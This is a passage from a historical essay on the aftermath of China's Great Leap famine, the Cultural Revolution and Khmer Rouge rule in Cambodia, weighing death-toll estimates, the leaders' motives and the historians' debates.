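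The purge spread far beyond Lushan. Over the following months the party branded more than three million cadres and party members "right opportunists", often for things they had said in the spring, when Mao was saying the same. Local leaders learned that reporting a low harvest could end their careers, and the state's share of the harvest rose to about 28 percent above its 1958 level. Communal kitchens ran out of food during the winter, and deaths peaked in the first months of 1960. Meng and colleagues think the leaders could have lowered quotas in time if they had believed Peng.

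Some of the worst suffering was in Xinyang, the prefecture that included the model commune at Chayashan. About a million of the prefecture's eight million people died. Local officials held back letters asking for help and searched for hidden grain while state storehouses in the area still held grain.

Mao did give up one false belief that winter, that killing sparrows would save grain. In November 1959 Zhang Jinfu, the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent him a report with detailed data on sparrows' diet. In March 1960 Mao ordered an end to the killing and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. Unlike Peng, Zhang did not command an army, and he had corrected Mao about sparrows without questioning the communes.

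### What Mao knew, and the "half die" remark

Mao knew before the Lushan conference that people were going hungry. In April 1959 he received a government report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces had run short of food, and he had it sent urgently to the provincial leaders. But in February he had circulated a report from Guangdong province claiming that the shortages there were false and that peasants had hidden the grain.

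The most quoted evidence against Mao comes from a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, cites the minutes, in which Mao said that people starve when food runs short, and that he would rather "let half of the people die" and feed the rest properly. In *A calamity made by man*, a review of two books on the famine, O'Neill considers this irrefutable proof that Mao condoned mass starvation.

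O'Neill also quotes the preceding sentence, in which Mao says that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap. The historian Anthony Garnaut and others have argued from the surrounding discussion that Mao was talking about industry. The planners had started more than a thousand large projects without the materials to finish them, and in their reading Mao wanted to starve half of the projects so that the rest could be completed. This seems more likely, because a remark about dying peasants would be out of place in a discussion of how to allocate resources among factories. Even so, it was a strange metaphor to use while he was receiving reports of hunger.

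An order Mao gave at the same meeting is better evidence of what he was willing to do, because it was meant literally. According to Dikötter, he told the party to collect up to a third of all the grain, much more than ever before.

Historians disagree about how to judge Mao. Xujun Eberlein, in a review quoted on the blog The Peking Duck, prefers the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng's account and complains that Dikötter reduces Mao to a sadistic tyrant. Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter's narrative can support the view that the leaders took a long time to grasp the scale of the catastrophe. The evidence fits the view that Mao foresaw some deaths from the spring of 1959 but badly underestimated their number, and it does not show that he wanted peasants to die. It also fits the view that he made the famine much worse at Lushan by punishing the people who could have told him more.

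When a full report on Xinyang finally reached Mao in the autumn of 1960, he concluded that bad elements had seized power there and that landlords were taking revenge. Stalin had given a similar explanation for starvation on the Don.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of excess deaths differ by a factor of more than two, mainly because scholars use different records.

| Deaths | Estimate by | Basis |
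|---|---|---|
| 17 million | Jiang Zhenghua | Official statistics, with corrections |
| 27–30 million | Several groups of demographers | Yearly death rates and three censuses |
| 32.5 million | Cao Shuji | Local histories |
| 36 million | Yang Jisheng | Provincial archives and internal party reports |
| At least 45 million | Frank Dikötter | Cao's figure, raised to match party archives |

The demographers could not begin work until the government released its suppressed statistics in the early 1980s (Garnaut 2014, *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*). Yang, whose foster father starved to death, spent more than a decade in provincial archives.

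Estimates of the famine's death toll depend heavily on the death rate each author treats as normal. Dikötter assumes 10 per 1,000. Ó Gráda thinks the rate was about 25 soon after the revolution and that the party could hardly have cut it to 10 in less than a decade. He points out that such a cut would have saved more than thirty million lives, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Dikötter's case. China had roughly 640 million people, so if the normal rate was 15, Dikötter's method would overstate famine deaths over three years by nearly ten million. The demographers' range of roughly 27 to 33 million is therefore safer, and Yang's figure is not far above it.

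Dikötter estimates that cadres beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death. Ó Gráda finds his evidence of such violence compelling, but calls the number a weakly supported guess. Most of the famine's victims starved, whereas disease causes most deaths in most famines. China's earlier public health work may partly explain the difference. The dead were overwhelmingly rural. In Anhui, the worst-hit province, the death rate rose 3.6-fold in the towns and almost eightfold in the countryside.

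Some Chinese accounts give far lower totals. An official party history gave a toll of ten million, according to Asia Sentinel's *China's Shiny New History* (2011). In 2013 Sun Jingxian, a mathematician, wrote in an official journal that fewer than 2.5 million people had died of malnutrition, and that the rest of those counted as dead were migrants who had dropped out of the household registers. But even an ally of Sun's pointed out that the 1964 census found fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census, and far fewer in the worst-hit provinces. Migration within China cannot explain the national decline.

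### The retreat and the Seven Thousand Cadres Conference

The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, after most of the victims had died. It sent recently recruited factory workers back to their villages, let families cook for themselves again and allowed them small plots for sweet potatoes. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more than it exported. The relief used up thirty million tons of reserves, enough by the calorie figures above to feed about 160 million people for a year on a working ration.

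In January 1962 about 7,000 officials, from the central leadership down to the counties, met in Beijing to agree on what had gone wrong. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told them that peasants in his home region of Hunan, which he had visited the previous spring, called the disaster three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Ó Gráda finds evidence of exceptionally bad weather at several weather stations, but hardly enough to explain why the harvest fell so much more in some regions than in others.

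Mao briefly criticised himself, accepting responsibility as chairman for the central leadership's mistakes. Lin Biao, who had replaced Peng as defence minister, told the delegates that things had gone wrong because people had not followed Mao closely enough. According to Garnaut, the prevailing view was that some people had died of malnutrition in isolated districts, mainly because of natural disasters and partly because of counter-revolutionaries in local government.

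The party kept the looser rules on farming and cleared many of the cadres it had purged after Lushan, but not Peng. Liu told the conference that much of Peng's letter had been factually correct and that a member of the Politburo had the right to write to the chairman. He said Peng's real offence was leading a party faction with foreign connections.

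## The Cultural Revolution, 1966–1976

Mao accepted the retreat from the Great Leap Forward, but within a few years he decided that the officials who had managed the retreat were betraying the revolution. In 1966, with the economy largely recovered, he called on students and workers to rise against the party he had led for three decades. The Great Proletarian Cultural Revolution, as he named it, ended only after his death in September 1976. It probably killed between one and two million people, far fewer than the famine. But it tests his sincerity more directly, because he was attacking the organisation through which he ruled.

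### Mao's theory of a new ruling class

By 1956 the Chinese government had taken over private industry and put most peasants into collective farms, so there was hardly a capitalist class left to fight. A party congress that year concluded that China's main problem was now its backward economy.

From 1962 Mao insisted that the bourgeoisie would survive throughout the socialist period and try to return to power through the Communist Party. He thought this had already happened in the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, whom the Chinese accused of "revisionism", meaning abandoning revolution while still using Marxist language.

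The party adopted Mao's theory in the *Circular of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, dated 16 May 1966. The circular claimed that representatives of the bourgeoisie had "sneaked into the party", the government and the army, and would seize power when they could. It said some were being trained as future leaders, "persons like Khrushchev", who were "still nestling beside us". Mao reasoned that a party in such hands could not cleanse itself, so ordinary people would have to expose and overthrow these officials, and do so again in later generations.

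Other Marxists had worried that communist officials might become a privileged class. Trotsky had said something similar about Stalin's officials, and the Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas had argued this in *The New Class* (1957). But Mao identified the new bourgeoisie mainly by its supposed outlook, so an official with no property and few privileges could belong to it.

It was also hard for anyone to show that Mao was wrong. The Central Committee's May 16 Circular rejected the slogan "everyone is equal before the truth" as bourgeois, which meant that a critic's class mattered more than his argument. It also warned that the party still trusted some of the traitors, so an official's record of loyalty could not clear him, just as it had not cleared Stalin's old colleagues in 1936.

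### Belief or lost authority

Many historians give a simpler explanation, that Mao wanted to regain the authority he had lost after the famine. *Brutal realities*, a review in the South China Morning Post, says Mao planned the whole decade solely to stay in power.

Mao's own words support part of this. In *Talk At The General Report Conference Of The Centre's Political Work* (1966), he complained that Deng Xiaoping, who ran the party's daily business, sat far away from him at meetings and had not given him a general report since 1959. In another talk that October, Mao said he did not like "being treated as a dead ancestor". According to *Between Destruction and Construction*, he also felt that Liu Shaoqi, the head of state and his expected successor, showed him less respect than before.

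Mao was also thinking about the dispute over the famine. The circular's main target was an official report that had tried to limit criticism of *Hai Rui Dismissed from Office*, a play by the historian Wu Han about an honest official who loses his post. Mao took the play as a defence of Peng Dehuai, whom he had dismissed at Lushan, and the Central Committee complained that the report barred critics from discussing the Lushan dismissals.

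But the division of power Mao resented predated the famine. CIA analysts pointed out that he had handed much of his authority to Liu and Deng in September 1956, two years before the Great Leap. In *Talk At The Central Work Conference* (1966), Mao said he had put himself in a "second line" because of the lessons of Stalin's rule, and that this had been a mistake because it allowed "independent kingdoms" to grow up. The famine probably weakened him as well.

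Rivalry alone does not easily explain the scale of the upheaval. By mid-August 1966 Mao had demoted Liu from second to eighth place in the leadership. If he had only wanted to defeat Liu, he could have stopped there, but five months later he encouraged rebels to overthrow local governments across the country. In the last year of his life, when he was very ill, he turned against Deng again because Deng was undoing the Cultural Revolution's policies. A defender of the power theory could answer that Liu's and Deng's appointees ran every province, and that Mao wanted to protect his reputation from a Chinese Khrushchev.

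Mao did not fully follow his own theory. In February 1967 rebels in Shanghai named their new government a commune, after the Paris Commune of 1871. He had them drop the name, asking where the party would fit.

The leading history of the period is *Mao's Last Revolution* (2006) by Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals. As Mitter (2008) summarises it, Mao feared for both his own position and the revolution, because he thought the party had grown stale and cared more for office than for change. The two motives together fit the evidence better than either alone, because Mao identified the revolution with himself and had little reason to distinguish defending it from defending his own position.

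In *Cultural Chaos* (Harvard Magazine, 2007), a review of the same book, Edward Steinfeld warns against imagining Mao as a "dreamy utopian" unaware of what his followers were doing. He writes that Mao had an abiding faith in the cleansing power of violence, knew by 1967 that China was close to civil war, and encouraged it. Mao may have been sincere about the new class and still welcomed the violence.

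### Red Guards, power seizures and the army

Students formed the first Red Guard groups in the early summer of 1966. They attacked teachers, officials and people from "bad" families, and about 12 million of them travelled to Beijing hoping to see Mao. Workers formed their own rebel groups in November. According to Walder and Chu (2020), ordinary officials also joined attacks on their bosses, which fits the account in Stanford News (2019) of a rebellion from within the party's own state.

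By December 1966 several large cities were becoming ungovernable. On 22 January 1967 Mao's allies in Beijing told rebels everywhere to seize power from local governments. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder 2014) traces what happened next, using published histories of 2,213 cities and counties. Almost half of these places recorded a seizure of power in January, and more than three-quarters had done so by the end of March. The army had intervened in 70 percent by then.

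The rebels then fought each other over who would rule. Mao later said that in 1967 the country was in an "all-round civil war". In the north-eastern city of Changchun, rebels built a radioactive bomb from equipment they found in a geological institute. In the southern city of Nanning, fighting in the spring of 1968 left about 50,000 people homeless.

Mao eventually decided to restore order. The authorities set up revolutionary committees made up of army officers, selected party officials and some rebel leaders. Only 18 percent of the cities and counties had one at the end of 1967, but more than 91 percent did by November 1968. The government sent millions of young people from the cities, including many former Red Guards, to live in the countryside.

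### Young believers

Steinfeld writes that many Chinese remember the exhilaration of joining the movement and are horrified by how eagerly they took part. Some have apologised in public.

On 5 August 1966, students at a girls' school in Beijing beat their deputy head, Bian Zhongyun, to death. Two weeks later, Song Binbin, a student leader at the school, pinned a Red Guard armband on Mao at a rally in Tiananmen Square. Mao told her that her name, meaning "suave", was not aggressive enough and that she should "be martial". In January 2014 Song went back to the school, bowed before a bust of Bian and apologised for failing to protect her teachers. She denied joining in the beating. Bian's widower, who had photographed her body the day after she died, rejected the apology.

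In February 1970, Zhang Hongbing, then sixteen, and his father reported his mother, Fang Zhongmou, after she criticised the cult of Mao and defended Liu Shaoqi during an argument at their home in Anhui. Zhang wrote that she deserved to be shot. The authorities executed her two months later. A court cleared her in 1980, and Zhang confessed his part in 2013.

Zhang spoke up although few people could have had a stronger personal reason to keep quiet, and so passed one test of sincerity that many leaders never faced. Fear may also have motivated him, since the authorities often punished the relatives of political offenders. But he has blamed himself and his beliefs, even though fear would have been a better excuse.

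Other people had more ordinary motives. Tufts University researchers say competition inside factories, schools and villages was one of the factors that worsened the violence. A denunciation could remove a rival or settle an old quarrel.

### Cleansing the class ranks

In the spring of 1968 the new revolutionary committees and the army began a campaign they called "Cleansing the Class Ranks". They targeted rebel groups first, then anyone with a suspect class origin, political past or foreign connection. Some victims were executed after political trials, some died from harsh interrogation, and others killed themselves while under investigation.

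Walder's team counted the deaths that local histories linked to particular events. The shares are calculated from his figures.

| Cause | Recorded deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battles between rebel factions | 30,937 | 18% |
| Other actions by rebels | 6,109 | 3% |
| Cleansing the Class Ranks | 96,109 | 55% |
| Other actions by the authorities | 34,269 | 19% |
| Unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

The authorities caused about three-quarters of the recorded deaths and more than 90 percent of the recorded cases of other persecution. Rebels, including the Red Guards, killed mostly other rebels. Memoirs mostly describe their attacks on teachers and officials, but those attacks caused a small share of the deaths.

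Local officials compiled these histories under party supervision, and the official story stressed the chaos the rebels had caused. Any political bias should therefore have made the authorities' share of the killings look too small. But the histories also drew on investigations after Mao's death into wrongful persecution, which may have recorded the victims of campaigns more fully than deaths in street fighting. For the rebels to have killed as many people as the authorities did, the histories would have had to omit more than two-thirds of the rebels' victims and none of the authorities'.

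The true totals are much higher than those in the table. An earlier study by Walder and Su (2003), *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, used 1,520 county histories to estimate between 750,000 and 1.5 million rural deaths, a similar number of permanent injuries and 36 million people persecuted. For the 2014 study, which included the cities, Walder worked roughly as follows:

1. The histories reported 232,799 deaths in total. Many editors gave no number, and his team entered those as zero.
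2. He left out the places with no number and applied the death rate in the others to the whole country, which gave 309,091.
3. For 17 places he could compare the published histories with mostly unpublished records. On average the histories had reported 26.7 percent of the deaths. Dividing 309,091 by 0.267 gives 1.16 million.
4. As a second method, he applied the death rate in the records for those 17 places, 2.1 per 1,000, to a population of 731 million. That gives 1.53 million.

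Walder concluded that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died, probably nearer the higher figure, and that 22 to 30 million were persecuted. The weak point of his estimate is that 17 places are very few for a country of China's size. Taken together, rather than averaged place by place, their histories had recorded only 15.5 percent of the deaths, which would raise the result of the third step to about two million. His own upper limit is 2.42 million, which assumes that the whole country was as violent as Guangxi, a southern region that had mass killings in 1968. In 2019 Stanford News reported his figure as 1.6 million.

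About two in every thousand Chinese died, compared with five to seven in every thousand Soviet citizens during the Great Terror by the estimates Walder uses. His data stop in 1971, so they leave out the killings in Shadian, a Muslim village in Yunnan. In 1975 Deng, briefly back in office, approved the use of troops there, and they killed more than 1,600 people.

### Liu Shaoqi and Peng Dehuai

Liu had joined the party in 1921, the year of its founding. He had spoken frankly about the famine in 1962, but he did not oppose purges. In the spring of 1966 he presided over the Politburo meeting that condemned Mayor Peng Zhen of Beijing and three other leaders. When he heard that one of them, General Luo Ruiqing, had survived a suicide attempt, he remarked that suicide required some technique.

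Within months Liu was the movement's main target. Red Guards denounced and beat him in 1967, and he spent the rest of his life under guard. Investigators built a case that he had betrayed the party to its enemies in the 1920s, and in October 1968 the Central Committee expelled him as a "renegade, hidden traitor and scab". Unlike Bukharin, he never had a public trial. He died in November 1969 after his guards denied him proper medical care, and officials cremated him under a false name.

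Peng Dehuai had been out of power for seven years when Red Guards seized him in Sichuan in December 1966 and took him to Beijing. They beat him, breaking his ribs. He spent his last years in custody writing accounts of his life for his interrogators, and died of cancer in 1974.

### The party's verdict of 1981

After Mao's death his successors arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies, together known as the Gang of Four. At her trial Jiang said she had acted only on Mao's orders. The party still had to explain Mao's own role. Deng, by then the country's most powerful leader, oversaw the drafting of the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981). He wanted such reviews to "unify the thinking of the whole Party" (quoted in China Daily, 2026). *Negotiating History* (Suettinger, 2017) treats the resolution as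 one of the most important cases of the party manipulating its own history.

The Central Committee still made large concessions. It held Mao chiefly responsible for a catastrophe and said that the supposed bourgeois headquarters inside the party had never existed. It called the charges against Liu a frame-up, said he and Peng had been "persecuted to death", and withdrew the condemnation of Peng at Lushan. It also admitted that the party had let Mao put himself above its collective leadership. It said bluntly that, contrary to Mao's theory, there was no basis for one class to overthrow another once the exploiting classes were gone.

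The resolution protected Mao's reputation by appealing to his sincerity. The Central Committee wrote that Mao had imagined his theory was Marxist and necessary, and that his error was "the error of a great proletarian revolutionary". The resolution separated his mistaken ideas from "Mao Zedong Thought", which remained the party's guiding doctrine, and blamed the worst crimes on Jiang's group and on Lin Biao, the defence minister, who had died in 1971. Both had supposedly acted behind Mao's back. The resolution also said that most people who joined the movement at the beginning did so out of faith in Mao and the party. This is believable, but it was also convenient for a party whose members had taken part in large numbers.

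The Central Committee gave no figure for the dead and did not mention the campaign to cleanse the class ranks. It credited the army with helping to stabilise the country but acknowledged "some negative consequences".

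## Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979

The Communist Party of Kampuchea, popularly known as the Khmer Rouge, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979 and renamed the country Democratic Kampuchea. About a fifth of the population died in those years. Neither Stalin nor Mao killed as large a share of his people as quickly. The Khmer Rouge leaders copied the communal kitchens and forced pace of the Great Leap Forward, which China had given up by 1962.

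### From Paris to Phnom Penh

Pol Pot, born Saloth Sar, came from a prosperous farming family and won a scholarship to study radio engineering in Paris in 1949. He joined the French Communist Party, failed his exams, and went home to teach history and geography at a private school, where pupils remembered him as gentle. Ieng Sary, later foreign minister, and Son Sen, later defence minister, belonged to the same circle of Marxist students in Paris and also became teachers. Khieu Samphan, later head of state, wrote a doctoral thesis in Paris on Cambodia's economy. As a member of parliament in the 1960s, he had a reputation for refusing bribes. Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, had studied in Bangkok.

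The *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) traces the party's history. It was issued by the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), the UN-backed tribunal that tried the surviving leaders. Pol Pot and Nuon Chea helped found the party at a secret congress in 1960. Pol Pot became its secretary in 1963, after his predecessor disappeared, and soon fled to the jungle to escape the police of Prince Norodom Sihanouk, then Cambodia's ruler. He spent most of the next twelve years in forest camps. The party was tiny for much of that time, so a teacher who only wanted a career had no reason to join it.

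War helped the party gain power. From 1969 American aircraft bombed Vietnamese communist bases in Cambodia, which drove the Vietnamese troops deeper into the country. In 1970 General Lon Nol overthrew Sihanouk with American support. Sihanouk then allied himself with the communists he had been hunting, and his support drew peasant recruits who knew nothing about Marx. The bombing, which continued until August 1973, brought them more recruits. The historian Ben Kiernan argues that Pol Pot could not have won without the bombing, which he estimates killed no more than 150,000 people. The National Research Council's *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises* (2001) reports later estimates of about 300,000 deaths or fewer for the whole war.

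### Emptying the cities

Khmer Rouge troops entered Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and ordered everyone to leave that day. About two million people, many of them refugees from the fighting and some of them hospital patients, set out on foot. Soldiers told them that the Americans were about to bomb the city and that they could return in a few days.

The evacuation also had an economic purpose. *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records* (Heder and Pheana, 2026) quotes a later radio broadcast that called the evacuees a new force for the rice fields and claimed they were "happy" to be going back to their birthplaces. The party called the evacuees "new people" and the peasants who had lived under its rule during the war "base people". An author quoted by Cultural Survival describes new people as "last on distribution lists, first on execution lists",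 and in many places they had smaller rations and no rights.

The government then closed the banks and markets and abolished money, paying people only in food. It had already printed banknotes but never issued them. According to Country Studies' *The Economy under the Khmer Rouge, 1975-79*, the leaders wanted a classless society of "perfect harmony" and thought private ownership was "the source of egoist feelings and consequently social injustices". From 1976 most families had to eat in communal halls, and cadres could punish people for gathering food on their own. The party also banned religious practice and chose people's spouses.

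Few Cambodians knew who was ruling them. Orders came from *Angkar*, "the Organisation". The party claimed, like Lenin's vanguard party, to rule in the workers' name, but it did not admit to being in power until September 1977, more than two years after it took over.

### Three tons per hectare

At a secret meeting in May 1975, the Central Committee decided to modernise agriculture within five to ten years and industrialise Cambodia within fifteen to twenty. The leaders planned to pay for this by exporting rice. Their Four-Year Plan, drafted in 1976, required an average harvest of three tons of unhusked rice per hectare, compared with a pre-war average of about one ton. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the target was far more than the country had ever produced.

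The plan allowed each person 312 kilograms of unhusked rice a year. At the 60 percent milling yield generally used in Party documents, that would have been about half a kilogram of milled rice a day, enough to live on. A cooperative of 1,000 people farming 300 hectares, roughly the pre-war ratio of people to rice land, would need 312 tons a year to meet this ration. At three tons per hectare, it would grow 900 tons and have 588 left for seed, reserves and export. At one ton per hectare, it would grow 300 tons, too little to meet the ration even if it kept no seed and delivered nothing to the state.

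The leaders had no good reason to expect harvests to triple. Most Cambodian rice depended on rain and grew on poor soil, and the war had killed many of the animals that pulled the ploughs. Many of the "new people" had never farmed. The party put them to work building dams and digging canals by hand, often without engineers, whom it distrusted as products of the old society. Some of the dams failed in the first heavy rains. Cadres also replaced small, irregular fields with large square ones, destroying banks that peasants had built to suit the slope of the land.

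As in the Great Leap Forward, many local officials dared not admit to a poor harvest and sent the state the share due from the harvest they were supposed to have grown. The party rewarded the districts that delivered most. A party letter that the Documentation Center of Cambodia publishes as *Honorary Red Flag Letter to the Central Committee, 1977* praises three districts with poor soil for pursuing the three-ton target and sending a large amount of rice to the state. One was Tram Kak, in the south-west. The ECCC found that Tram Kak had periods of acute food shortage under the Khmer Rouge and that people there died of hunger.

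Officials claimed that Cambodia was feeding itself without foreign help. Heder and Pheana found in the commerce ministry's secret files that China gave about 60,500 tons of rice in 1975, enough to feed some 320,000 people for a year on the planned ration. As far as the files show, the rice went to state institutions and the army. China also supplied two million hoes and, according to its own trade figures, sold more to Cambodia than it bought from it every year.

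The leaders were therefore lying about self-reliance, but it is harder to say whether they were lying about the harvest. They set the same goals in secret meetings as they announced on the radio, which suggests that they believed in them. Heder and Pheana caution, however, that plans presented to party officials in private may also have been propaganda, since the leaders were telling their subordinates what they wanted them to believe.

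### Hunger as sabotage

In 1976 Ieng Thirith, the minister of social affairs, toured the north-west, where the party had sent hundreds of thousands of new people. She found people hungry, ill and without proper shelter. Years later she told the American journalist Elizabeth Becker that these conditions had seemed strange to her because they were against the leadership's orders, and that she had concluded that enemy agents had got into the party's ranks.

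In a report to party officials in December 1976, Pol Pot said there was a sickness inside the party that the leaders could not yet locate, and compared hidden traitors to microbes that would rot society from within. The first year's harvest had fallen short of the party's target of three tons of rice per hectare. The leaders were certain the target was achievable, so they concluded that the cadres in charge must have been lazy or committed sabotage. They purged the officials of the north-west and replaced them with cadres from other zones, who kept the same target and knew what had happened to their predecessors. Food became still scarcer in much of the region.

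In a September 1977 speech, quoted in Facts and Details' *Khmer Rouge Economy, Labor Policy and Agriculture*, Pol Pot claimed that people were "basically assured of all needs in all fields". Twenty years later, he still blamed Vietnamese agents for the hunger, telling the journalist Nate Thayer, "There was rice, but they didn't give rice to the population".

### How many people died

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so demographers have to reconstruct the population from both ends. Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, gives one of the simplest calculations:

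1. About 7.89 million people were living in Cambodia in April 1975, after the regime had expelled 150,000 ethnic Vietnamese.
2. With births and normal deaths, growth of about 1 percent a year would have given 8.21 million by January 1979.
3. A count made in 1980 implies that only about 6.36 million were alive.
4. The difference is 1.85 million excess deaths.

Estimates of the death toll depend heavily on the population assumed for 1975, which nobody counted. In *The boundaries of genocide* (2015), the demographer Patrick Heuveline therefore worked forward from the 1962 census and backward from the 1998 one, using a range of plausible values for each of 47 quantities, such as birth rates and the number of refugees. He ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The median result was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 percent of everyone alive in the country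 during those years, and 95 percent of the results fell between 1.2 and 2.8 million. He estimates that a boy born under those conditions could expect to live about eight years.

The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge announced 3.3 million deaths after collecting reports from relatives, without checking how many people it had counted twice. Craig Etcheson, an American researcher, later suggested that this figure might be nearly right, because surveyors had mapped mass graves said to contain 1.1 million bodies. Kiernan objects that nobody had dug up most of the graves and that some held people who had died of hunger or disease. Heuveline's model gives less than a 1 percent chance that the total exceeded three million.

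Estimates of the share of deaths caused by killing have risen to around half. For years most people thought that hunger, overwork and disease had caused the great majority. In 1997 Thayer wrote that the regime had killed perhaps 200,000 people, and that about seven people died of starvation or disease for each person killed. Heuveline compared the ages of the dead with the pattern that hunger and disease usually produce, found far more young men than expected, and attributed the excess to violence. His middle estimate is 1.09 million violent deaths, more than 80 percent of them men and boys. The tribunal's demographers, Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths in all, 800,000 to 1.3 million of them violent, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results*.

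Kiernan's estimates by group in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996) are based on about 500 family interviews and are less certain than the national total.

| Group | Population in April 1975 | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer base people | 4,500,000 | 675,000 | 15% |
| Khmer new people | 2,600,000 | 650,000 | 25% |
| Ethnic Chinese | 430,000 | 215,000 | 50% |
| Cham (a Muslim minority) | 250,000 | 90,000 | 36% |
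| Ethnic Vietnamese who stayed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |

The Cham figures are the most disputed because researchers disagree about how many Cham there were before 1975. The historian Michael Vickery estimated 191,000, with a loss of about 11,000 or somewhat more. Kiernan started from the 29,786 Cham men on the 1955 electoral roll and projected the population forward to about 250,000. Ysa Osman, a Cambodian researcher, accepts a figure of 700,000 based on the memories of Cham elders, which gives a death rate above 70 percent. Kiernan's method is the soundest because it starts from a count.

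### S-21 and the purge of the party

The regime turned a Phnom Penh high school, now known as Tuol Sleng, into a secret prison code-named S-21. Its commander, Duch, was a former mathematics teacher. The ECCC found that the prison's main purpose was to hold party members and soldiers suspected of being enemies, and that guards executed at least 11,742 prisoners there or at a nearby killing ground, Choeung Ek. Thayer puts the number of victims at 16,000. Historians usually estimate that well over half of the prisoners came from the regime's own ranks. Many of these were low-ranking young soldiers and factory workers whose commander had already been purged. The rest included Lon Nol's former officials, Vietnamese prisoners and the children of other prisoners.

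Interrogators beat prisoners, gave them electric shocks, suffocated them and pulled out their nails until they wrote confessions. As in Stalin's Terror, prisoners had to name accomplices, whom the police could then arrest. In a note of September 1976 about Ya, the party's chief in the north-east, Duch told the interrogators that he had reported to the Organisation that morning. He said they could now use the "hot method" on Ya for long periods, "even if you slip and it kills him" (quoted in Thayer 1997, *'Am I a savage person?'*). The permission to kill Ya suggests that they did not expect to learn much from him.

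Hu Nim, the information minister, had been a left-wing member of parliament before joining the guerrillas. In 1977 he confessed at the S-21 prison to having worked for the CIA for years, and wrote that he was not a human being but an animal. The prison staff killed him that July. Vorn Vet, who had sat on the Central Committee since 1960 and directed the economy, survived until late 1978. By then the police had also arrested Ruos Nhim, party secretary of the north-west, where people were going hungry.

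Only six of the 22 members of the Central Committee survived the regime unscathed, according to Thayer. The others died, or survived only because the Vietnamese army arrived in time. So nearly three-quarters fell victim to their own party, about the same share as in Stalin's Central Committee during the Great Terror. But party members were again a small share of all victims. The tribunal could establish 11,742 executions at S-21, about 1 percent of Heuveline's estimate of violent deaths. Most people died in their villages or at local security centres.

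### The Eastern Zone, 1978

The largest purge was in the Eastern Zone, along the border with Vietnam. Its secretary, Sao Phim, had been in the leadership since 1960. Its troops had done much of the fighting in a border war that the Khmer Rouge had provoked by raiding Vietnamese villages. When the war went badly, the leaders suspected treason, and in May 1978 they sent forces from other zones against the eastern army. Sao Phim tried to reach Pol Pot to explain himself, apparently thinking that someone else had ordered the attack. He killed himself in June, when troops came for him.

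The leaders then treated the whole population of the Eastern Zone as suspect. Cadres marched hundreds of thousands of easterners west and killed many on arrival, accusing them of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". Kiernan estimates that at least 100,000 people died. Most were ethnic Khmer peasants, often base people, the class in whose name the party ruled.

The purge also helped end the regime. Officers who had escaped across the border, including Heng Samrin, returned with the Vietnamese army in December 1978, and Phnom Penh fell on 7 January 1979. Heng Samrin became head of the new government.

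### Race, peasants or Marxism-Leninism

Vickery, in *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984), argued that the revolution was more peasant than Marxist. In his view, poor villagers hated the towns that had taxed and despised them, and their anger swept the party leaders along. He relied on refugees' accounts, which showed that conditions differed sharply between zones and even between neighbouring districts. A single plan enforced from the centre would not easily produce such differences. His estimate of the death toll, about 740,000, also made the regime look more like a violent peasant rising than a programme of killing, but it is below the likely range in Heuveline's model.

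Kiernan takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the leaders had firm control from above and were driven more by ideas of race than of class. His evidence includes the destruction of the Vietnamese who stayed in Cambodia and a May 1978 radio broadcast that urged each Cambodian soldier to kill thirty Vietnamese. The high death rates among the Cham and Chinese also support his view. But according to Cultural Survival, the regime did not execute the Chinese for their race, and they died mainly because nearly all of them lived in towns and became new people. If Kiernan's figures are right, that cannot be the whole explanation, since the Chinese died at twice the rate of Khmer new people. Chinese traders may have had fewer relatives in the villages and less experience of farming.

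The historian David Chandler sees the Khmer Rouge leaders primarily as Marxist-Leninists. He traces their plan, collective farms and vanguard party to the communist tradition, and in *Voices from S-21* (1999) he compares the prison's confessions with those of the Moscow trials. Steve Heder goes further in a 1997 critique of Kiernan, arguing that Marxism-Leninism can itself produce racial killing if a party assigns a class character to whole peoples and treats some of them as agents of a foreign enemy. Philip Short, in his 2004 biography of Pol Pot, thinks the leaders' Marxism was superficial. He finds deeper roots in Cambodian culture, including the Buddhist ideal of giving up the self, and calls the regime a slave state. He rejects the charge of genocide on the grounds that the leaders wanted to enslave the population rather than exterminate it.

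The ECCC concluded that orders to kill the Cham in two regions came from the top, which is hard to reconcile with Vickery's view that the leaders followed the peasants. It also found that the regime expelled ethnic Vietnamese until the end of 1976 and set out to destroy them only from April 1977. Hatred of the Vietnamese was old, so it cannot by itself explain the change of policy. War with Vietnam and the hunt for agents inside the party explain the timing better.

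The judges described the leaders' aim as an atheistic, homogenous society of worker-peasants without ethnic, religious or class differences. If that is right, race and class were not really rival motives. A Cham who refused pork and a shopkeeper who hid his gold both stood in the way of making everyone the same. The killing of the easterners was political, though the perpetrators described it in racial terms. Kiernan is right that the regime singled out the Vietnamese as a people. On the whole, though, Chandler and Heder have the stronger case, because most of the victims were Khmer and Marxism-Leninism explains the plan that starved them.

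### Pol Pot's own verdict and the tribunal's

In 1997 the remnants of the Khmer Rouge were living in the jungle at Anlong Veng, near the Thai border. Pol Pot had ordered the murder of his old comrade Son Sen, who was killed along with fourteen members of his family. Pol Pot's commanders then arrested him and let the journalist Nate Thayer interview him on 16 October.

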